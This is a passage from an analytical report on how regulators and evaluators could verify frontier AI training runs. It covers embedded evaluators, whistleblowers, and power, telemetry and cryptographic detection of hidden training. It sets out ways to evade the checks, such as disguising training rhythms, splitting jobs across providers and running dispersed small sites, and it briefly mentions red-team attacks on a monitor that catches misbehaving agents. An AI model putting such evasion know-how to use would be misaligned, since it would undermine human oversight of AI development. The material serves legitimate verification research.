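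Neither Reuters nor UA.News lists training compute or training plans among the subjects closed to METR, so METR can probably see them if Anthropic's risk teams can. It is unclear from the two accounts whether those teams see plans for future runs. In its autumn 2026 review, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which would have been hard without knowing roughly when the company had trained its internal models. The review is therefore decent evidence that METR had access to past training dates, but weaker evidence that it had access to planned ones.

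Publication is less clear. METR may report on "practices", and a false start date would seem to fall under that heading. A compute figure is more awkward because it can give away part of the architecture. The European Commission's formula for estimating compute from a model's design also works in reverse:

number of parameters ≈ training compute ÷ (6 × number of training tokens)

If METR published that a model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 trillion tokens to train, anyone could calculate that it had about 500 billion parameters. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, that figure would be the number used per token. Anthropic could reasonably call the parameter count a detail of the architecture. Publishing only the compute figure would reveal much less, and publishing a start date would reveal nothing about the design. But UA.News says only that the redaction categories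 "include" the three it names, so another category might cover commercial plans.

METR could avoid most of this difficulty by publishing a judgement instead of a number, for example that the compute figure a company gave its regulator was right to within 10%. The regulator would have the figure, and the public would know that an outsider had checked it. METR would need permission to see the filing and discuss confidential findings with the agency. The published terms don't mention such permission.

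METR seems to have focused on other work so far. Up to 5 November 2026, its list of publications, *Updates*, includes reviews of risk reports, tests of models before release and attacks on monitoring systems, but no review of a training schedule.

### The argument over publication

Anthropic's terms came after hard bargaining. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence" within days. Yet two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed, and a week later the company announced the arrangement with METR.

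The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. Another would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second restriction seems fairly harmless if the evaluators' organisation has enough staff to send different people to each company. Observers could do more damage, because an engineer who knows that a scheduled run has quietly started is unlikely to tell an evaluator with a company observer present.

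Anthropic told Reuters that the report of significant control didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. These replies are consistent with most of what the sources said. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, so how much the evaluator can publish depends on how broadly the company defines "confidential".

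A report can still be useful with redactions. METR stated that, except where noted, no information redacted from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the developer to hide bad news.

An outside evaluator that needs a developer's invitation for future work has some reason to consider how the developer will react to its report. METR and Redwood Research said that they had kept everything important to their conclusions in the Hugging Face report, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. To their credit, they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

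### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. The six evaluators will receive as much material as employees do, including training records, incident reports and test results, and will spend most of their time keeping up with it. Krell would treat the arrangement as a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

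He is probably right about an audit of the whole company. The objection is weaker for training runs, because large runs are easy to pick out of a complete log. Suppose a company's clusters ran 20,000 jobs in three months and the evaluators had time to look closely at 200. To find a frontier run, they would sort the jobs by size rather than pick 200 at random, which would give them only a 1% chance of including any particular job. A job on 50,000 chips for 30 days uses 36 million chip-hours, so it would be near the top of the sorted list.

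A company could split the run into 100 smaller jobs to keep it off the top of the list. A random sample of 1% of jobs would then include at least one piece about 63% of the time, though the evaluators would still have to recognise it. Six people with full logs could probably do this work well. They would find it much harder to spot one dishonest answer among millions of test transcripts, or to notice that a risk assessment had left out an unusual danger.

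Outside evaluators also have limited money and staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It also reports that METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, most of METR's staff.

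METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. Faculty is in a different position because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, puts Accenture's fee at $1 billion over five years, which would be very high for evaluation alone.

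The same article objects that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose cofounder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Hot Air goes further and treats the whole field of AI safety as a tool of Amodei and his associates. These ties are a good reason to have more than one evaluator and to let someone other than the company choose them, but they don't explain why METR publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report.

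### What OpenAI and other developers have done

Altman promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI's systems, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, CNBC reported. It did let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee run a narrower test. They spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

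From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their unedited written reasoning. The pilot was about misaligned agents, but a regulator could use the same method to learn what models exist before release. If a company shows an evaluator its best internal model every three months, the evaluator will see a new one within three months of its first appearance, provided the company really shows its best.

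By 2 December, Mowshowitz thought the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought the companies meant well but were holding back access to protect their intellectual property.

### Government tests and the White House accord

Government testers have far more experience assessing models than verifying schedules. By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with five companies and had completed more than 40 assessments. These assessments examine a model the company has handed over, so they don't show when the company will start its next run, how many chips it has booked, or whether engineers have been using the model for weeks.

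Test results are also harder to interpret than a schedule. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, said evaluations were getting less accurate as AI systems became more complex. By contrast, it is easy to tell whether a log records a job on 50,000 chips on 3 December. A government could therefore verify schedules without waiting for better tests of AI behaviour, but it would need access to company records, which testing a model doesn't provide.

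The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't provide that access either. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". According to Reuters, the accord left open how the reviews should work. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring a firm to review its safety policies once a year, without showing the firm any training plans.

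Some legislators want to give outside checks a firmer legal basis. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that two representatives introduced in July, would use private verifiers licensed by the government. In September, California's governor signed two related bills, one creating a state framework for such verifiers and the other creating a registry of AI auditors.

### The comparison with bank examiners

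Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The physical arrangement is indeed similar, with outsiders at desks among the staff. The legal position is very different, as a comparison with examiners at American national banks shows:

| | Bank examiners and their agency | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Federal law | The company's consent |
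| Records | All the affairs of the bank | Internal systems, with exclusions |
| Questions | Can question staff under oath and issue subpoenas | Can ask, but can't compel an answer |
| Obstruction | A federal crime | No special penalty |
| Response to a problem | Orders to stop, fines, removal of managers | A published criticism |
| Publication | Examination reports are mostly confidential | Its own assessments, with redactions |
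| Funding | Fees that banks must pay | Mostly donations |

If Anthropic refused to show METR a cluster's job records, METR could complain publicly or leave, whereas a bank that refused its examiner would be breaking the law. The threat of leaving has some force because a departure would embarrass a company that has advertised its openness. The threat is weakest when the company has something serious to hide, since news of an access dispute may then be much less damaging than the truth.

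METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish what it finds, including to Anthropic's rivals, investors and regulators. Bank examiners report mainly to their agency and the bank, so the public may not hear of a problem for years. For training schedules, it would probably work best to combine an examiner's right to see the records, a confidential report to the agency, and a short public statement on whether the company's account was accurate.

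Regulators don't always use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them. That was a failure of will or judgement, and evaluators with no legal powers can't be expected to do better when a company ignores them.

### Employees as a source

Employees can often answer an evaluator's question before the evaluator finds the right file. Dozens of people may know when a large run started because they prepared the data, reserved the chips or responded when the job crashed. An evaluator can ask several of them separately and compare their answers. METR has interviewed key Anthropic employees since its first pilot review, published in October 2025 (METR, 2025).

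Interviews are most useful in private. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to the private interviews. In a public letter with more than 200 signatures, evaluators and researchers also ask for protection from retaliation.

The need for protection became clear when OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026. OpenAI told CNBC that they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

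Fear of this kind could matter more than the loss of any one source. Suppose 50 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If a well-publicised dismissal cuts each employee's chance of speaking out to 0.5%, the chance that at least one does falls to about 22%. These percentages are invented, and real colleagues influence each other, but a company can evidently become much harder for outsiders to learn about without firing many people.

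California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier AI developers who report concerns. A developer may not punish these employees or use contracts to silence them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

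SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps for anyone who wants to report on training. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only keeps a pretraining run going may not be covered. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator, even one who works on site. And since SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose start dates, a false start date wouldn't normally break its transparency rules. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too requires a suspected breach of some law.

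Securities law may be more useful at Anthropic. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. An Anthropic employee who knew that the company had lied to investors about delaying its next model would now have that protection if they told the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the European Union, the general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

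Employees' disclosures so far have mostly been about danger and working conditions. In 2024, former OpenAI staff exposed exit agreements that put people's shares at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae observes that Amodei's essay, published soon afterwards, repeated much of Coxon's diagnosis. Neither the OpenAI disclosure nor Coxon's included the compute or start date of a training run. Staff may regard such figures as ordinary trade secrets, and they have little reason to risk their jobs over a date unless they think it hides something dangerous.

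## Can training be detected without trusting the developer?

Training a frontier model takes chips, buildings and electricity, which leave physical evidence even if a company turns evaluators away or dismisses employees who talk. Detecting hidden training from this evidence requires finding the computers and then working out what they are doing. Large data centres are now fairly easy to find. In 2026 researchers made a lot of progress on telling training apart from other work, though mostly in simulations and small experiments. Nobody seems to have published a test on a cluster of thousands of chips.

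### Finding the buildings

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power the site can use. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across. This is enough to identify cooling units and to watch equipment arrive. States already use such images to check compliance with arms agreements.

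Going from power to computing capacity leaves more room for error. Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate Abilene, which rest on public evidence, work out at about 0.81 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 1.27 for the different chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site. An analyst who had the right power figure for Abilene but assumed the wrong chips would get

824,000 kW ÷ 1.27 kW ≈ 650,000 H100 equivalents

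which is 36% below Epoch AI's estimate of 1,019,000. Nobody would overlook the site because of that error, but it could matter a lot to a rule that caps a site's capacity. Images also can't show how many racks are full or what the chips are doing.

Infrared images can show whether equipment is running. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American nonprofit, photographed xAI's data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The company had applied for a permit for 15. The mayor said only 15 were on, but thermal images showed heat coming from at least 33.

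Permits are often the earliest public sign of a data centre, because a company usually needs them before it can build. They may list the site's generators, cooling equipment and floor area. But as the Memphis case shows, a permit application records only what the company asked for, so someone still has to compare it with what the company built. A government that wanted to keep a site secret presumably wouldn't publish a permit for it.

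Power connections are also hard to hide, since a utility usually has to plan for a very large customer years in advance. But the utility's records don't include electricity that a site generates for itself, as in Memphis. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption would stand out less. These measures would probably make construction slower and more expensive, but that may not deter a government that badly wants to hide something.

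These methods work best for large sites. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That average of 150 kilowatts is less than a thousandth of what 100,000 recent chips would draw, and many ordinary buildings use as much.

### Following the chips and the customers

Chip sales records can reveal a large cluster before anyone switches it on. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments look for sudden surges in chip imports that a region's declared data centres can't explain, and that banks report unusual purchases of AI hardware. The United States already monitors military exports in a similar way. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the State Department can check a buyer before granting a licence, before the goods ship, and after they arrive.

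The records become less reliable after the first sale. A buyer can resell chips or act for someone else through a shell company, and import records don't cover chips that a country makes itself. Many older chips also changed hands before anybody thought of registering them.

A trusted server could in principle check a chip's location by sending a challenge that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, thinks such checks would be powerful if enough chips supported them, partly because it would be a warning if many chips stopped responding. He also notes that today's chips don't have this feature, and that manufacturers can't add it to many of those already in use.

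A cloud provider's customer records show who rented the chips. Banks must identify their customers, and Ansari describes a similar duty for cloud providers to check each customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Biden's order, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers. Ansari also relays a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

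At 40% utilisation and the rounded speed of an H100, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If each provider had to report any customer who reached a quarter of that, or about 17 million, a customer could avoid being reported by dividing the work equally among five providers, using about 14 million at each. An agency that added up the providers' totals would get the full 69 million, but only if it knew that the five accounts belonged to the same customer. Chip-hour counts are therefore of little use without identity checks, and neither helps with companies that own their data centres, such as Meta and SpaceXAI.

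### Why training has a rhythm

The pattern of a site's power use over time can show what its chips are doing, because large training runs use power in a regular rhythm. The amount of power the site uses doesn't show this.

Most large runs are synchronous, so all the chips go through each training step together. Each chip does calculations on its share of the data, then exchanges results with the others so that they all update the model in the same way. None of them can start the next step until the slowest has finished. The calculations use much more power than the exchange, and thousands of chips switch between the two at the same time, so the power use of the whole site rises and falls with each step.

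*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites published measurements in which this cycle lasts about one second. Calculation fills 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. If a run draws 200 megawatts during calculation, its power use would drop by about 60 megawatts and recover about once a second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

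Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually has no such rhythm. New requests constantly arrive as others finish, so the chips' workload and power use fluctuate irregularly.

### Following the rhythm at the power meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that needs only a meter on the site's power supply. The verifier installs and owns the meter, and the operator controls everything behind it. The main difficulty is that the rhythm of the training steps drifts. An overheated chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal.

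They solved this with a method that engineers use to follow submarines by sonar and that astronomers use to search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then searches for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest score:

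score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N − J) ÷ N

Here N is the number of frames, and L₁ is the natural logarithm of how far the chosen frequency in the first frame stands above that frame's median. J is the total number of steps the path takes between neighbouring frequencies. Training produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so a path can follow it with few steps. Inference produces scattered peaks, and if a path jumps between them, the increase in J cancels most of the gain in L. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

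Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on simulated data centres. A single large job, training or inference, accounted for 90% of each site's peak AI load, with several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. They set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings from the inference sites would cause a false alarm. The tracker found every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

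The meter doesn't have to be sophisticated. The tracker worked about as well with two readings a second as with 20, as long as each reading averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Two a second was enough partly because the simulated meter didn't filter out fast fluctuations. A meter that did would need about 3.4 readings a second. An ordinary billing meter wouldn't work, because it typically records totals for 15 minutes or an hour.

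### What happens when the operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise a run, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still found at least 95% of the five-minute recordings. Making the training schedule extremely irregular was the only approach that hid more than a quarter of them, and its strongest form hid 73%.

A frontier run lasts far longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine evidence from many recordings. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free recordings that scored at least as high, and turn it into a multiplier:

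multiplier = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A recording with p = 0.01 gives a multiplier of 5, and one with p = 0.5 gives about 0.7. The verifier keeps a running product of these multipliers and raises an alarm when it passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with p = 0.01 would do this, because 5⁵ = 3,125. At a site with no large training run, the multiplier averages about 1, so if the recordings are independent, the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test gave three false alarms, which is consistent with that 0.1% limit.

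With this test, the verifier caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer observation would help little with the 26 runs, out of 200, that were still undetected. For 25 of them, the evidence wasn't growing on average, so the test would never have flagged them.

The strongest disguise for a training run also raised the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93%, or by 81% after the operator tuned the training settings to suit it. A 90-day run would therefore take between 163 and 174 days on the same chips, giving inspectors and whistleblowers nearly twice as long to notice it.

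Every power recording in the study was simulated, which is a major limitation. The model of training power uses published measurements, but the researchers who built it couldn't test it closely against real facilities because detailed power data from those sites is proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. They measured the overhead of hiding training on real hardware, but only on a single A100 chip, and the 93% figure comes from a language model with 30 million parameters. Nobody knows whether a frontier developer would face the same overhead. The figures of 96% and 87% are therefore predictions about real data centres, and a trial at one working site would be more useful than further simulations.

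The tracker also has known gaps. It detects synchronous training with a rhythm in a certain range, so it could miss some newer methods that don't need the chips to be synchronized. Batteries that smooth a site's demand for the grid could also flatten the signal. A second meter between the batteries and the chips should recover it, since the chips' own consumption would still rise and fall.

### How much should a regulator read into an alarm?

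A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but it adds up over many sites. Suppose an agency applies the test once a day to 500 data centres, none of which is hiding anything:

500 × 0.001 = 0.5 false alarms a day

A test that raises one false alarm every two days will raise about 180 a year. If two secret training runs also start during the year and the test catches both, only about 1% of the alarms will be genuine. An agency that fined a company after every alarm would almost always punish an innocent operator, so an alarm should lead to a further check rather than a penalty.

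Without the combined daily test, there would be too many false alarms. Each site makes 288 five-minute recordings a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate per recording would produce about 1,440 false alarms a day across 500 sites. The agency has to restart the combined test regularly, and in the example it does so daily. Otherwise, the running product would usually be close to zero after a day without training, and a training run that began the next morning would take a long time to raise it again.

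In practice, false alarms probably won't be spread evenly across sites. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that looked like training but weren't, including a program unrelated to AI with a similar cycle and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. The three classifiers they tried labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues also expect that some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, may have a training-like rhythm. If 20 of the 500 sites did such work every day, those sites alone could cause 20 false alarms a day.

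The further check can take little effort. The agency could ask which job was running and compare the answer with the site's job records. It could also ask the operator to stop that job for ten minutes. If the rhythm continued, the operator's explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete. Once an inspector has confirmed a harmless cause, the agency can add it to a list for that site, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known interference from their own instruments. An operator who learned what was on the list might try to disguise training as one of the entries, so the agency would have to repeat the check now and then.

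An alarm also doesn't show how large a training run is. If a company is legally allowed to train small models, the meter will detect the rhythm of those runs too. Even when a company has declared a run, confirming what it contains requires other evidence.

### Readings from the chips

Measurements closer to the chips give more detail. Nvidia chips constantly report readings such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or training data.

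The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether a chip was training a model. On runs it hadn't seen, it was right 98.2% of the time. It found 98.9% of the training but mislabelled 3.06% of the non-training work. At that rate, a cloud provider with 10,000 chips that did only inference would have about 306 chips to look into, though it could rule out many at once if they were all running the same job.

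Here, unlike at the site's meter, power is useful because training needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. To learn from text, a chip has to read it and then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the reading. A developer trying to disguise training can shift when that energy is used, but can't eliminate it without doing less training.

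Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds improving the disguises and the classifier in turn. Each time, the classifier learned to recognise every disguise it had been shown. Unfamiliar disguises are a better test, and the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average against those from outsiders. It did much worse against an opponent who had studied its inner workings, detecting between 43% and 87% of such attacks when it hadn't trained on that kind. Disguised training on several chips at once was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, although the largest machine in the study had eight.

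The bigger weakness is that the readings may not be trustworthy. If a customer rents chips, the cloud provider can take the readings itself, and the customer can't normally change them. If the developer owns the data centre, it controls the software that reports the readings and could send false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware prevents this, but chips don't yet have it. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. For now, this method suits cloud providers that want to check on their customers, but not a regulator who distrusts the owner of the chips.

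Inexpensive power measurements taken outside the chip could provide a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the chip reported. With some of the disguises, the gap rose to 180 to 230 watts because other parts of the computer were doing extra work to hide the training. A meter on each rack might detect the same kind of gap.

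### A clamp on the cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by clamping a current sensor around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with an Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). They recorded 17 AI models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate on model families that weren't in its training data. It was less reliable when training was disguised in one unfamiliar way, but a second test, which looks for weight updates, restored detection to at least 98%. The disguises they tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

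A classifier of this kind learns from examples of disguised training, and an operator may invent a disguise that isn't among them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that didn't resemble it. He tested this in November, again on one H200. On the day of the main test, the system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These were real measurements, but the model had just 168 million parameters.

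One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but sensors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, which is unmanageable. Putting sensors on a random sample would be more practical. If a tenth of the chips were secretly training, 50 sensors would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, and about five would probably go off together. The same 50 sensors would produce about 136 false alarms a day, but several at once should be rare if the errors are independent. The verifier would have to choose the sample and change it occasionally so that the operator couldn't move training to chips without sensors.

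This approach depends heavily on the original recording. Kimpson found that if the recording leaves out some kind of permitted work, the system usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier soon knows something is wrong. It is worse if the operator contaminates the recording with training, because the system may then miss hidden training without raising extra alarms. The verifier can test for some of these failures by running a known training job. In one case, the failed system flagged 0.17% of such training, while a working one flagged 100%. But this test doesn't expose every kind of contamination, so an inspector should also supervise the original recording closely.

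Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have reported one in the half year since, but their figures all come from simulations or from machines with at most eight chips.

### Training spread over many small sites

Meters and sensors can only detect training at sites the verifier knows about. A developer could in theory split a run among many sites that are too small to attract attention. Training methods that need less communication between sites have made this more plausible.

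MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require states to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold in the Commerce Department's abandoned draft rule was about 6,300 times higher. A site with 16 H100s might use around 20 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect. The proposal counts chips in different places as one cluster if they work together over a network, so it forbids dispersed training. But an inspector who found one small site would have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger network.

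Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated how far a developer could get with sites below this limit and ordinary internet connections, if it was willing to train for up to two years:

| Training compute | Rule it would exceed | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's proposed ban | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
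| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows how much quality the developer would lose. In the largest case, it would spend $3.8 billion to get a model no better than one trained in a single data centre with about a fifth of the compute. A company that could build openly would have no reason to do this, and MIRI calls the costs unappealing but not prohibitive.

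The simulation extrapolates a long way. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less than the largest simulated case, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes the developer has enough fresh data, which is generous at that scale.

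MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a small change to the rule in response, requiring states to also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits how large a model each site can hold, so the developer would need about five times as many sites. MIRI said in April that this nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman's paper in May put the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost, because each site needs a building, deliveries and technicians.

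Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of being reported during the run, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports any of n sites is then 0.999ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is about 99% with 4,706 sites, 16% with 170 sites, and 3% with 34 sites. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to expose a very large hidden network but could easily miss a small one.

An inspector who finds one site may be able to trace the others through its equipment, staff and payments. Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic, because most of it is encrypted and each site would need less capacity than an average American home connection provides.

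He is more hopeful about a chip registry, since dispersed training is inefficient and needs extra chips. He rates both whistleblower programmes and a registry with location checks as highly effective against a company. Against a state, he rates the registry as medium and whistleblower programmes as low. The registry would have to be very nearly complete to catch the smaller networks, because the 34-site example uses fewer than 600 chips, about 0.04% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

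## Can a developer prove what a training run did without giving away its secrets?

Registries and power meters can't show which model a site is training, what data went into it, or whether the declared compute figure is right. An inspector with the code, data and weights could determine most of this, but those are the secrets a developer most wants to protect. So researchers have looked for methods in which the developer commits to a full record of the run, and an inspector tests small pieces of that record without taking any of it away.

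*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after an older language model, set out the scheme that much of the later work starts from. It offered a design with a list of open problems, not a working system, and was written with both domestic regulators and rival states in mind.

### Fingerprints, a record and a spot check

The fingerprints in the scheme are hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing one bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a file without showing it by handing over its hash.

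The scheme then works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly pauses work, copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding into the developer's own storage, and records a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in innocent weights just before each one.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run: the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from along the way. It gives the inspector hashes of all this.
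3. The inspector picks some chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the recorded hashes. The developer has to show which transcript each hash belongs to.
4. The inspector picks some segments of the transcript, each of which runs from one checkpoint to the next. A computer that both sides trust starts from the first checkpoint and repeats the declared training on the declared data.
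5. If the result is close enough to the second checkpoint, the segment passes. The inspector learns whether the hashes matched and the segments passed, and doesn't see the data or the weights.

Chip inspections are meant to catch training runs that the developer never reported, and few chips need inspecting if the run is large. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a legal threshold of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Shavit calculated that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance that any run reaching twice the threshold is caught within 30 days of ending. This assumes that each chip records a fingerprint about once every ten days. With a threshold at the level of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP), the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year, so the method is practical almost exclusively for frontier runs.

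Inspectors re-run segments to catch false descriptions of a training run they already know about. In a crude case, a developer could claim that the fingerprinted weights were just the random numbers a new model starts with, and that no training had happened yet. Shavit proposes that every run start from weights generated by a public random-number generator and a short seed, so that the inspector can recreate them. This also stops a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

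### How many segments should an inspector repeat?

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of segments are false and the inspector checks 30 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 1% are false, the inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a related design, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a false record when 0.1% of records are false. The number of checks needed depends on how small a share of false segments the inspector wants to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the run.

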